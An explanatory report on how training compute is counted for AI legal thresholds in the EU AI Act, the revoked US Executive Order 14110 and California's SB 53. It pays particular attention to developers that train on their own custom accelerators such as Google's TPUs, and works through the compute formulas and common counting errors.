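# Counting training compute on custom AI chips for legal thresholds

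## What training compute is and who trains on their own chips

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train an AI model. A large language model, the kind that matters most here, has billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, computers run text through the model, measure how far its predictions are from the actual text, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this over trillions of words, and almost all of the operations are multiplications and additions. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute has grown about fourfold every year since 2010.

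Some laws now impose duties based on training compute. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for general-purpose models at 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 uses 10^26, as did US Executive Order 14110 until it was revoked. A developer near one of these thresholds has to calculate its total, and the government may want to check it. Both tasks are easier when the developer bought or rented its chips from another company than when it designed the chips itself and runs them in its own data centers.

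### Work and speed

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, as an integer of fixed length scaled by a power of a fixed base, much like scientific notation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step on these numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it slightly more broadly, as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving them. Read literally, that definition would include storing a number, which chip makers don't count in their speed figures.

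FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures speed, much as kilometres measure distance and kilometres per hour measure speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU). GPUs were first made for computer graphics and are now the standard hardware for AI. The A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP over a week (604,800 seconds). At that rate, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers use thousands of chips at once.

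The plural "FLOPs" causes confusion because writers use it for both a number of operations and a speed. In the forum discussion *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”*, one commenter had to work out which of the two was meant by a figure of 10^23 for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The commenter reasoned that it could not be a speed, since the fastest supercomputer in the world managed only about 10^18 FLOP/s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that shares its main title with Heim and Koessler's paper, points out that Executive Order 14110 contained limits on both quantities. Besides the limit on training runs, the order required companies to report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster exactly at that limit, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations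 in under twelve days.

Developers sometimes report neither figure and instead give chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they worked. Chip-hours are hard to interpret without knowing which chip was used. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists peak speeds of 459, 918 and 2,307 trillion FLOP/s for three generations of Google's own accelerators, all for 16-bit numbers, so the fastest can potentially do five times as much work in an hour as the slowest.

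### Why a multiply-and-add counts as two

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network goes into computing the outputs of its layers. For each output, the chip multiplies every input to the layer by a parameter and adds the product to a running sum. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so each pass through it takes a million multiplications and a million additions. That makes two million FLOP, or about two per parameter.

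Many chips perform a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, the fused multiply-add, which can lead to miscounting. The textbook convention is to count both operations. For example, UT Austin's *Counting flops*, a set of university course notes, treats *n* fused multiply-adds as 2*n* flops. But Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research organisation that keeps records of AI systems and their training, warns that some profilers (programs that tally a model's operations) count each fused multiply-add once because it is one instruction.

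Epoch AI counts a fused multiply-add as two operations because chip makers usually do the same when they calculate peak speeds. Multiplying a peak speed by a running time therefore usually builds in that convention. Nvidia defines the peak speed of its chips as the number of cores times the clock frequency times two, and attributes the factor of two to the fused multiply-add. In its companion piece on measuring FLOP, Epoch AI calls this its interpretation of Nvidia's statement and notes that the convention behind a given peak figure is not entirely certain.

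Whether a combined multiply-and-add counts as one operation or two can determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. If a profiler reports 6 × 10^24 multiply-and-adds for a training run, counting each as one FLOP puts the run below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The proper conversion, at two FLOP each, gives 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The AI Act's definition does not say how to treat the combined instruction, but "any mathematical operation" most naturally covers the multiplication and the addition separately, which is also how chip datasheets count them.

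### Why lawmakers chose it

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), a legal article, describes compute thresholds as an easy way for legislators to pick out the few models that might cause serious harm, so that they can require reports and evaluations for those and leave the rest alone. Recital 111 of the AI Act calls cumulative training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and there is decent evidence for this. Erben and colleagues reproduce a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute tended to predict text better. Compute can also be forecast before training, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities needs a finished model. Developers allocate their chips up front, so, according to Recital 112, they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers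 typically know one to three weeks before the main run begins. Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares small firms and applies to the richest ones.

The approximation is rough. The same study finds that compute predicts average performance across many tasks far better than it predicts performance on any particular task, and a regulator may be worried about a particular task, such as help with a cyberattack. Cheap refinements after the main run further weaken the link between compute and capability. Heim and Koessler report that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning, one of the most common, usually costs about 1% as much as the main run. They conclude that compute should serve as an "initial filter" that brings a model to a regulator's attention, and that compute alone should generally not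 determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. This seems right, because a filter can be crude if it is early, cheap and hard to evade.

Heim and Koessler argue that another advantage of compute is that people outside the developer can verify it. They suggest that companies supplying computing power could confirm how much a customer used without learning the customer's secrets. Custom chips put this advantage in doubt because it depends on the supplier and the developer being different companies.

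### Custom accelerators and their users

An accelerator is a chip built to do the matrix arithmetic of AI, which consists of very large blocks of multiplications and additions. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known accelerators, and many developers have trained on them. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of the related H800 chips, according to Erben and colleagues. A custom accelerator is one that a company designs, or has another firm design, for its own operations.

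Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the oldest of the major examples. Ironwood, the seventh generation, comes in pods of up to 9,216 connected chips. Each chip has a peak speed of 2,307 trillion FLOP/s, which gives a full pod a peak of about 2.1 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At that speed, a pod would perform 10^25 operations in five and a half days and 10^26 in about 54 days. Real training runs don't sustain this peak, so they would take considerably longer.

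Features of custom hardware can also cause counting errors. Each Ironwood chip contains two dies, and JAX, a programming framework for AI, shows each chip as two devices, so a full pod appears as 18,432 devices. An engineer who mistook that number for the chip count and multiplied it by the published speed per chip would get twice the correct total.

Google has trained its Gemini models on its own TPUs since the first ones in 2023. It uses TPUs so regularly that, when a paper doesn't name the hardware, Epoch AI's guide treats a Google author as a sign that the model was probably trained on them. Amazon trained its Nova models on both its own Trainium chips and Nvidia GPUs. Huawei, which has limited access to American chips, has trained Pangu models on its own Ascend accelerators.

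Microsoft and Meta also design accelerators, called Maia and MTIA, but neither company can safely be listed as training large language models on its own chips as of late 2026. Microsoft has presented Maia mainly as hardware for running finished models. Meta built MTIA first for the ranking and recommendation systems behind its feeds and advertising, and trained Llama on Nvidia chips. Any such list is hard to keep current, because developers do not have to disclose which chips trained which model and may use several kinds at once.

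Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains on Nvidia GPUs and on custom chips that other companies designed, namely Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. It rents TPU capacity from Google and Trainium capacity from Amazon. For anyone trying to verify a compute figure, Anthropic is therefore closer to a firm that rents GPUs than to Google.

### Who else holds the records

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let a developer estimate training compute by multiplying four quantities: the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and their average utilisation, meaning the share of that peak they achieved. The formula applies to "GPUs or other hardware units", so it also covers custom accelerators, though fewer people know the inputs for those chips.

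| How the developer gets its chips | Who else knows the number of chips and the hours | Source of the peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Buys GPUs | The seller knows how many it sold, but not how long they ran | The seller's public datasheet |
| Rents GPUs | The cloud company, which bills for them | The chip maker's public datasheet |
| Rents another firm's custom chips | The firm that owns the chips | That firm's documentation for customers |
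| Designs and runs its own | Possibly nobody | Its own publications, if there are any |

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company collects data on its workloads for billing and performance monitoring, Erben and colleagues note, and a regulator who obtained the data could work out at least an upper bound on the size of a training run. Customers may have records too. Google Cloud, for example, gives those who reserve TPU capacity in one particular mode a full view of the hardware's utilisation. The two companies then hold overlapping records of the same work, and either could contradict the other's account. If a developer divides its work between suppliers, as Anthropic can between Google and Amazon, each supplier sees only its own share.

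When a developer trains on its own chips, there may be no second company involved. Erben and colleagues note that data from cloud companies may be less valuable when the model's developer and the cloud provider are "part of the same company", as they are at Google. Google also rents out its TPUs, so it publishes a peak speed for Ironwood, which makes one of the four inputs public. The number of chips in a given Gemini run, the hours they ran and their utilisation stay private unless Google discloses them. A firm that kept its accelerators for itself would have no commercial reason to publish even the peak speed.

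A purchased GPU has a public datasheet and a seller, and a rented one has an invoice, but a developer that trains on its own accelerators may be the only party that has all the inputs to the compute calculation. To judge that developer's compute figure, a reader needs to know how closely outsiders can estimate it, what a regulator can do to check it, and whether the remaining error is large enough to put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

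## The thresholds in US, EU and California law

Of the three main laws that use a compute threshold, only the EU's AI Act results in a regulator receiving a figure for training compute. The US executive order required developers above its threshold to report on their plans, security and tests, and California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety documents and report accidents. In both cases, developers decide for themselves whether they are above the threshold.

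### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register (2023), the US government's official journal, published it two days later. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were trained on broad data, worked in many contexts and could perform well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

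That description is hard to apply to a model that doesn't exist yet, and the order also set numerical thresholds. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, which it could do at any time, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" (integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23.

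Under a separate test for equipment, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines stood in a single data center, shared a network faster than 100 gigabits per second and had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. At the 16-bit peak speed that Google publishes for Ironwood, five full pods on one such network (46,080 chips) would have qualified, with about 1.06 × 10^20 FLOP/s. This test is much easier to check than a training total because it requires only a chip count and a peak speed, not knowledge of what the chips did or for how long.

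The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules that would have required cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their services to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The provisional test was again 10^26 operations on a cluster of that size. Because the cloud company, as owner of the chips, would have filed the report, the rules would have added no information about companies that train in their own data centers.

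Developers had to report their training activities, the security measures around them, who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behavior. The list did not include the compute total. The order defined a floating-point operation as the AI Act does, but gave no procedure for adding the operations up.

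In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have had to email BIS every quarter if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have listed everything planned until 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing.

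Under the proposal, a multiply-and-add counted as two operations, and training included fine-tuning as well as the main run. A cluster's maximum speed had to be calculated without sparsity, a hardware feature that skips multiplications by zero and lets chip makers advertise higher speeds. BIS also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center and raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second.

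The proposal also had no rule for converting chips and hours into operations, and no rule for utilisation. It applied the threshold to "any AI model training run", so it is unclear whether a developer should add later fine-tuning to the main run or compare each with 10^26 separately.

Some companies did file reports, though not under this rule. On 26 January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. LawAI, a research organisation that studies AI and law, describes the survey as a one-off. Days later, the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report to the government (Norman-Diamond, Fox News, 2024). The survey answers are confidential, so the public doesn't know who replied or whether anyone gave a compute figure. BIS estimated in its proposal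 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that 10^26 was higher than the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use".

The quarterly notices never began. The rule was still only a proposal in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies. President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. A second order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January, told officials to review everything the government had done under the revoked order. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports but left the Defense Production Act in place, and a later president could use that act to ask for the same information.

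### The EU AI Act

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are difficult to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission then doesn't have to prove what the model can do, because the provider has to show that the presumption is wrong.

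A provider is a company or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere, so the rules cover Google's Gemini models as well as a French company's. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which also give the formula for estimating compute, a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A chess program or a weather model falls outside the rules even if its training used more, because it can perform only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

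The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The second condition matters more in practice because a full Ironwood pod at peak speed could reach the threshold in under a week. A developer that waited until then could finish a fast run before its notice was due. The guidelines therefore tell providers to estimate total compute before the main training run starts, and providers must notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. Otherwise, they must track actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists, because later training could still bring the total above the threshold. A company that substantially modifies someone else's systemic-risk model may also have to notify the Commission.

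The notice has to give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. For a company with its own chips, this explanation may be the only document outside the company that gives the peak speed and utilisation it used. Rounding to two figures can hide that a total is above the threshold, since 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP becomes 1.0 × 10^25, the threshold itself. This rounding error is small next to the 30% error that the Commission accepts in the estimate.

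**Contesting the classification.** A provider above the threshold can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. This argument concerns the model's capabilities and doesn't dispute the compute figure. The provider can submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include details such as the number of parameters and of training examples. These would also help the Commission check the compute figure, since training compute is typically proportional to the product of the two.

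The burden of proof is on the provider, which can't use safety measures as an argument. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good safeguards is still a model with systemic risk, and the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties. Before rejecting a provider's case, the Commission must send it a draft decision and give it a chance to respond. The duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, but it can reopen the case if the facts change substantially or the information turns out to be wrong.

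The chance of winning such a case depends on what other companies have built. The Commission expects the standard for "the most advanced models" to rise, and it will also consider how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A model slightly above 10^25 FLOP should therefore have a better chance of escaping the classification each year, as long as the leading models keep improving.

The Commission can also designate a model, even one below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider, and the duties count from the moment the model qualified. Undercounting compute may therefore delay a provider's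 duties without removing them.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The list does not have to include compute figures. Outsiders can expect to learn which models the Commission considers to be above the compute threshold or otherwise in the class, but not how many operations were used to train them.

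These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, a year later, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Its AI Office has been receiving information from providers since 2025 and says it prefers to settle questions through informal talks with them, which it calls technical compliance dialogues. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes some recruitment software. It left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

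There is no official European technical standard for general-purpose models either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write one. For now, providers that want official instructions on counting have to rely on the guidelines.

### The dispute over 10^25

Several governments and experts think the EU threshold is too low. France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article from the regulatory news service MLex. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and prominent voice on AI risk, supported a revision along with a new mechanism for rebutting the presumption. The Act already has a procedure for that,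 so they presumably wanted an easier one.

The Commission can change the thresholds without a new law. Under Article 51(3), it "shall adopt delegated acts", which are measures it adopts under powers the law gives it, to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block a delegated act by objecting, normally within three months, but neither has to approve it. "Shall" suggests an obligation, but "when necessary" leaves the Commission to judge when it arises, so it would be difficult to show that the Commission has broken the law by waiting.

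The case for raising the threshold rests on the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models. Such models now use much more compute than they did when negotiators agreed on the threshold in 2023. If compute has kept growing fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, it has increased 32-fold in two and a half years. A threshold that had grown at the same rate would now be around 3 × 10^26, which is higher than California's. Without a change, the presumption will apply to more and more models that are far from the most advanced, and each provider will have to notify the Commission and perhaps argue that its model should be exempt.

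One reason to leave the threshold unchanged is that companies plan training runs months ahead and need to know which rules will apply. Another is that a model doesn't become less dangerous because a better one exists, so someone who thinks 10^25 FLOP was enough to cause concern in 2023 may well think it still is. The second argument fits poorly with the Act's definition, which compares models with each other, but it is reasonable as an argument about risk.

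The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. In 2025, Bertuzzi reported that it planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the threshold out of the wider effort to simplify EU digital law, which produced the Digital Omnibus. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities and gave work on the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months and that the Commission still had not committed to an update. The Commission appears to have made no decision since then, and the threshold was still 10^25 in late 2026.

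A higher threshold could make accurate counting more important for developers with custom chips. The largest of these developers probably train their leading models with so much more than 10^25 FLOP that a counting error wouldn't change whether the models cross the threshold. An error might change that if the Commission raised the threshold closer to the compute those models use.

### California's SB 53

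Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 22757.11 of the state's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A foundation model is one that was trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks.

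The law applies to developers before their models reach the compute threshold. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started to train one and has used "or intends to use" enough compute to qualify. On the first day of a three-month run meant to exceed 10^26 operations, the developer is already a frontier developer, although the model isn't yet a frontier model. As evidence of intent, a company that rents chips will usually have a contract for a certain amount of capacity, but one that owns its chips may have only internal plans, which it can change without telling anyone.

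Some duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that can afford to design its own accelerators will almost always meet this test. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

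All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These include theft of model weights and loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. Developers do not have to tell the state that a model has crossed 10^26 or disclose its total training compute.

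Section 22757.11 does not define an operation or specify a counting method. It is unclear whether a multiply-and-add is one operation or two, and whether a developer may calculate its total from the number of chips and the hours they ran. A developer could reasonably follow the Commission's guidelines or the convention in the abandoned BIS proposal, but SB 53's definitions refer to neither.

California's threshold may change, though the state has no equivalent of the EU's delegated act. Starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year and recommend updates. The legislature then decides whether to amend the law.

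New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 have both adopted California's threshold of 10^26. A developer could in principle make one calculation for all three states if each law counts the same work toward the total. In the EU, the developer would already have had to notify the Commission at a tenth of the states' threshold.

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
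|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences) | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations |
| Who is covered | Companies developing dual-use foundation models; owners of large clusters | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever based | Frontier developers, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
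| When duties begin | When a company shows an intent to develop such a model | When the model qualifies; notice due within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that it will | When training starts, if the developer intends to exceed the threshold |
| Compute figure goes to the government | Not expressly required | Yes, to two significant figures, with the method | No |
| Counting method | None; the proposed rule counted a multiply-and-add as two operations | In non-binding guidelines | None in the definitions |
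| Who can change the number | Secretary of Commerce | Commission, by delegated act | State legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| Status in late 2026 | Revoked in January 2025 | Applies since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 |

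## Two ways to count the operations in a training run

The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives two formulas for estimating training compute. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and utilisation. The architecture-based method multiplies the model's size by the amount of data it processed. Providers may use either formula, or another method, if in their best judgement the error is no more than 30% of the figure they report.

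A hypothetical training run, called the example run, shows how the methods work. A developer trains a language model on a full pod of 9,216 Ironwood TPUs for 90 days, and the chips average 40% of their peak speed.

### Chips, time and speed

The hardware-based formula is C = N × L × H × U, where C is the training compute. The table gives the other four quantities for the example run.

| Quantity | Meaning | Example run |
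|---|---|---|
| N | Number of chips | 9,216 |
| L | Time they ran, in seconds | 7,776,000 (90 days) |
| H | Peak speed of one chip | 2,307 TFLOP/s |
| U | Utilisation, the average share of the peak achieved | 40% |
| C | Training compute | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP |

The peak speed is the one Google Cloud lists for BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used for training. The listed peak speed for 8-bit numbers is twice as high, so the developer has to know which format the run used.

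At this rate the pod performs about 7.3 × 10^23 operations a day. It passes the EU threshold of 10^25 after about 14 days and would need about 136 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26. The example run ends well above the EU threshold but below California's.

L and U have to describe the same period. If the pod stood idle for 10 of the 90 days, 40% utilisation over the whole period is the same as 45% over the 80 days it ran. A developer that multiplied 90 days by 45% would overstate the total by an eighth.

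When the number of chips changes during a run, the Commission instructs developers to apply the formula to each period separately and add the results. If the developer in the example had only half the pod for the first 30 days, the total would fall to 5.5 × 10^25.

The annex also contains worked examples based on real models, which it doesn't name. The published description of one language model, Model H, gave only the chip-hours, 370,000 on Nvidia's H100. The Commission multiplied these by the chip's peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50% to get 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It needed the peak speed, which Nvidia publishes, but not the number of chips or the length of the run, because only the product of those two affects the answer.

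### The trap in a mixed fleet

A company may train a model on several generations of its own chips. In that case, the Commission instructs it to average the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. The Commission also calls for an average utilisation but doesn't explain how to weight it. Weighting it by the number of chips as well, which is the obvious choice, gives the wrong answer whenever utilisation differs between chip types.

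Suppose half the chips are TPU v5p, an older Google chip with a peak of 459 TFLOP/s, running at 50% utilisation, and the other half are Ironwoods running at 20%. Ironwood's utilisation could plausibly be lower, although this gap is large. Google Cloud's figures imply that Ironwood can fetch only about half as much data from memory per operation as v5p, so it is more likely to sit idle waiting for data.

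| | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Utilisation | Achieved speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 459 | 50% | 230 |
| Ironwood | 2,307 | 20% | 461 |
| Product of the two averages | 1,383 | 35% | 484 |
| True average | | | 345 |

Multiplying the averages overstates the speed by 40%, because it applies some of the slow chips' high utilisation to the fast chips. If 9,216 chips in this mix trained a model for 30 days, a developer using this method would report 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and notify the Commission, even though the true total would be 8.3 × 10^24, below the threshold.

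The error can also make a model appear to be below the threshold when it is above it. If the utilisation figures are swapped, so that the Ironwoods run at 50% and the older chips at 20%, the product of the averages is still 484 TFLOP/s, but the true average is 623 TFLOP/s. After 25 days the developer would calculate 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but the true total would be 1.2 × 10^25.

In both cases the error is about 29% of the reported figure, just inside the Commission's 30% margin, which leaves almost no room for mistakes in the other inputs. The developer can avoid this error by calculating the compute for each type of chip and adding the results, or by weighting utilisation by peak speed. In the original mix, the weighted utilisation is about 25%, and 25% of 1,383 is 345.

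### Parameters and tokens

The architecture-based formula for a large language model's training compute is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes during training. If the example model has 275 billion parameters and trains on 40 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the hardware-based method. The example's numbers were chosen to match, and the two methods' estimates for real runs usually differ somewhat.

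D counts a token each time the model processes it. The developer of Model G, another of the Commission's examples, ran the model through 61 billion tokens of data 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. Using the size of the dataset alone would have given a result 164 times too low.

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of a single layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online TPU training guide How To Scale Your Model, derives it in three steps.

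In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction using two operations per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition.

In the backward pass, the training program calculates how to change the parameters to reduce the error. It starts at the last layer and works back, calculating two results for each layer. The first is how the error would change if each parameter changed, which the program uses to adjust the parameters. The second is how the error would change if each of the layer's inputs changed. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer before, so the program uses this result to do the same calculations for that layer.

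In matrix notation, if the inputs A and the parameters B give the outputs C = AB, and E is the error, the two results are

∂E/∂B = Aᵀ(∂E/∂C) and ∂E/∂A = (∂E/∂C)Bᵀ.

For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, the backward pass does two more of the same size. Each of the three takes two operations per parameter per token, so the backward pass takes four and the whole cycle takes six.

The formula leaves out the step that updates the parameters. Epoch AI notes that developers usually do this once for a large batch of tokens, so it adds very few operations per token. If the example run processes 4 million tokens between updates, and an update takes ten operations per parameter, the updates add ten operations to every 24 million. The formula also omits minor steps such as normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers. The hardware-based method includes all these steps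 automatically.

### When six per parameter is wrong

The short formula leaves out more operations as texts get longer. Most modern language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the others in the same text. Part of this work multiplies tokens' representations by one another without using any parameters, so the formula doesn't include it. In a longer text, each token has to be compared with more tokens, which adds more of these multiplications.

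In *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for the systems that train and run language models, researchers use a fuller formula for the operations per token:

6 × (active parameters − embedding parameters) + 12 × layers × width × length of text.

The embedding parameters form a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Looking up an entry takes no arithmetic, so the researchers subtract these parameters. Width is the number of attention heads (units that each do part of the comparison) times the size of each head.

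A model with 64 layers and a width of 16,384 has about 275 billion parameters under the proportions that How To Scale Your Model treats as typical, so it could be the model in the example run. If all its training texts were 8,192 tokens long, attention would add 6.25% and raise the total from 6.6 × 10^25 to 7.0 × 10^25. If they were all 131,072 tokens long, attention would add 100% and raise the total to 1.3 × 10^26. That is above California's threshold, but the short formula would still give 6.6 × 10^25, which is below it.

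The short formula usually works because developers rarely train mostly on texts that long. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B mainly on texts of about 8,000 tokens and used texts of 131,000 tokens for about 5% of the training. Erben and colleagues report that the short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this model and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

The Commission restricts the short formula to large models to ensure that attention is negligible, but its test for "large" doesn't do this. A model passes if it has significantly more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context, the text it takes in at once. For a context of 131,072 tokens, that means significantly more than about 11,000 parameters. The smallest model among the Commission's examples has 600 million, so in practice any language model would pass. A useful test would compare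 the number of parameters with twice the product of layers, width and length of text. For the model above, that figure is 275 billion at 131,072 tokens, equal to its number of parameters, so the test would correctly show that the short formula misses half the work.

Many large models are mixture-of-experts models, which divide some of their layers into blocks called experts and send each token through only a few of them, typically two. Only the parameters a token passes through, called the active parameters, generate operations. The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters because it offers the formula for dense models, in which every parameter is active. A developer that applied this definition literally to a mixture-of-experts model would overcount. If the 275 billion active parameters in the example run belonged to a model with 1.1 trillion in total, the literal calculation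 would give 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, four times the correct figure.

**Frozen parameters.** Developers sometimes add an ability, such as reading images, to a finished model by training new parameters and leaving the old ones unchanged, or frozen. Training skips the two of the six operations that calculate how to change a parameter when that parameter is frozen. The other four usually remain, because the error still has to be carried back through the frozen layer. Erben and colleagues therefore multiply the number of tokens by the sum of four times all the parameters and twice those being trained. If a developer froze the example model, added 25 billion new parameters and trained on a further trillion tokens, this would give 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting six operations for every parameter would give 1.8 × 10^24. Four is still too many for frozen layers at the very start of a model, because there are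 no trained layers before them to carry the error back to.

Some image models apply the same small set of parameters to every part of a picture, so one parameter can be used in thousands of operations. For these models, Epoch AI recommends counting two forward-pass operations per connection in the network rather than per parameter.

### How well the methods agree, and what they require

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models from Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They correlated strongly (R² = 0.897), but correlation is a weak test of accuracy when some models in a set used many times more compute than others.

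The spread is wider than the study's discussion suggests. Erben and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Epoch AI that the two methods differ by a factor of two at most. With an average of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 0.68, the counts for at least a few of the 23 models very likely differed by more than that. The models are also a selective group, because the comparison can include only those whose developers publish all the inputs, and few do.

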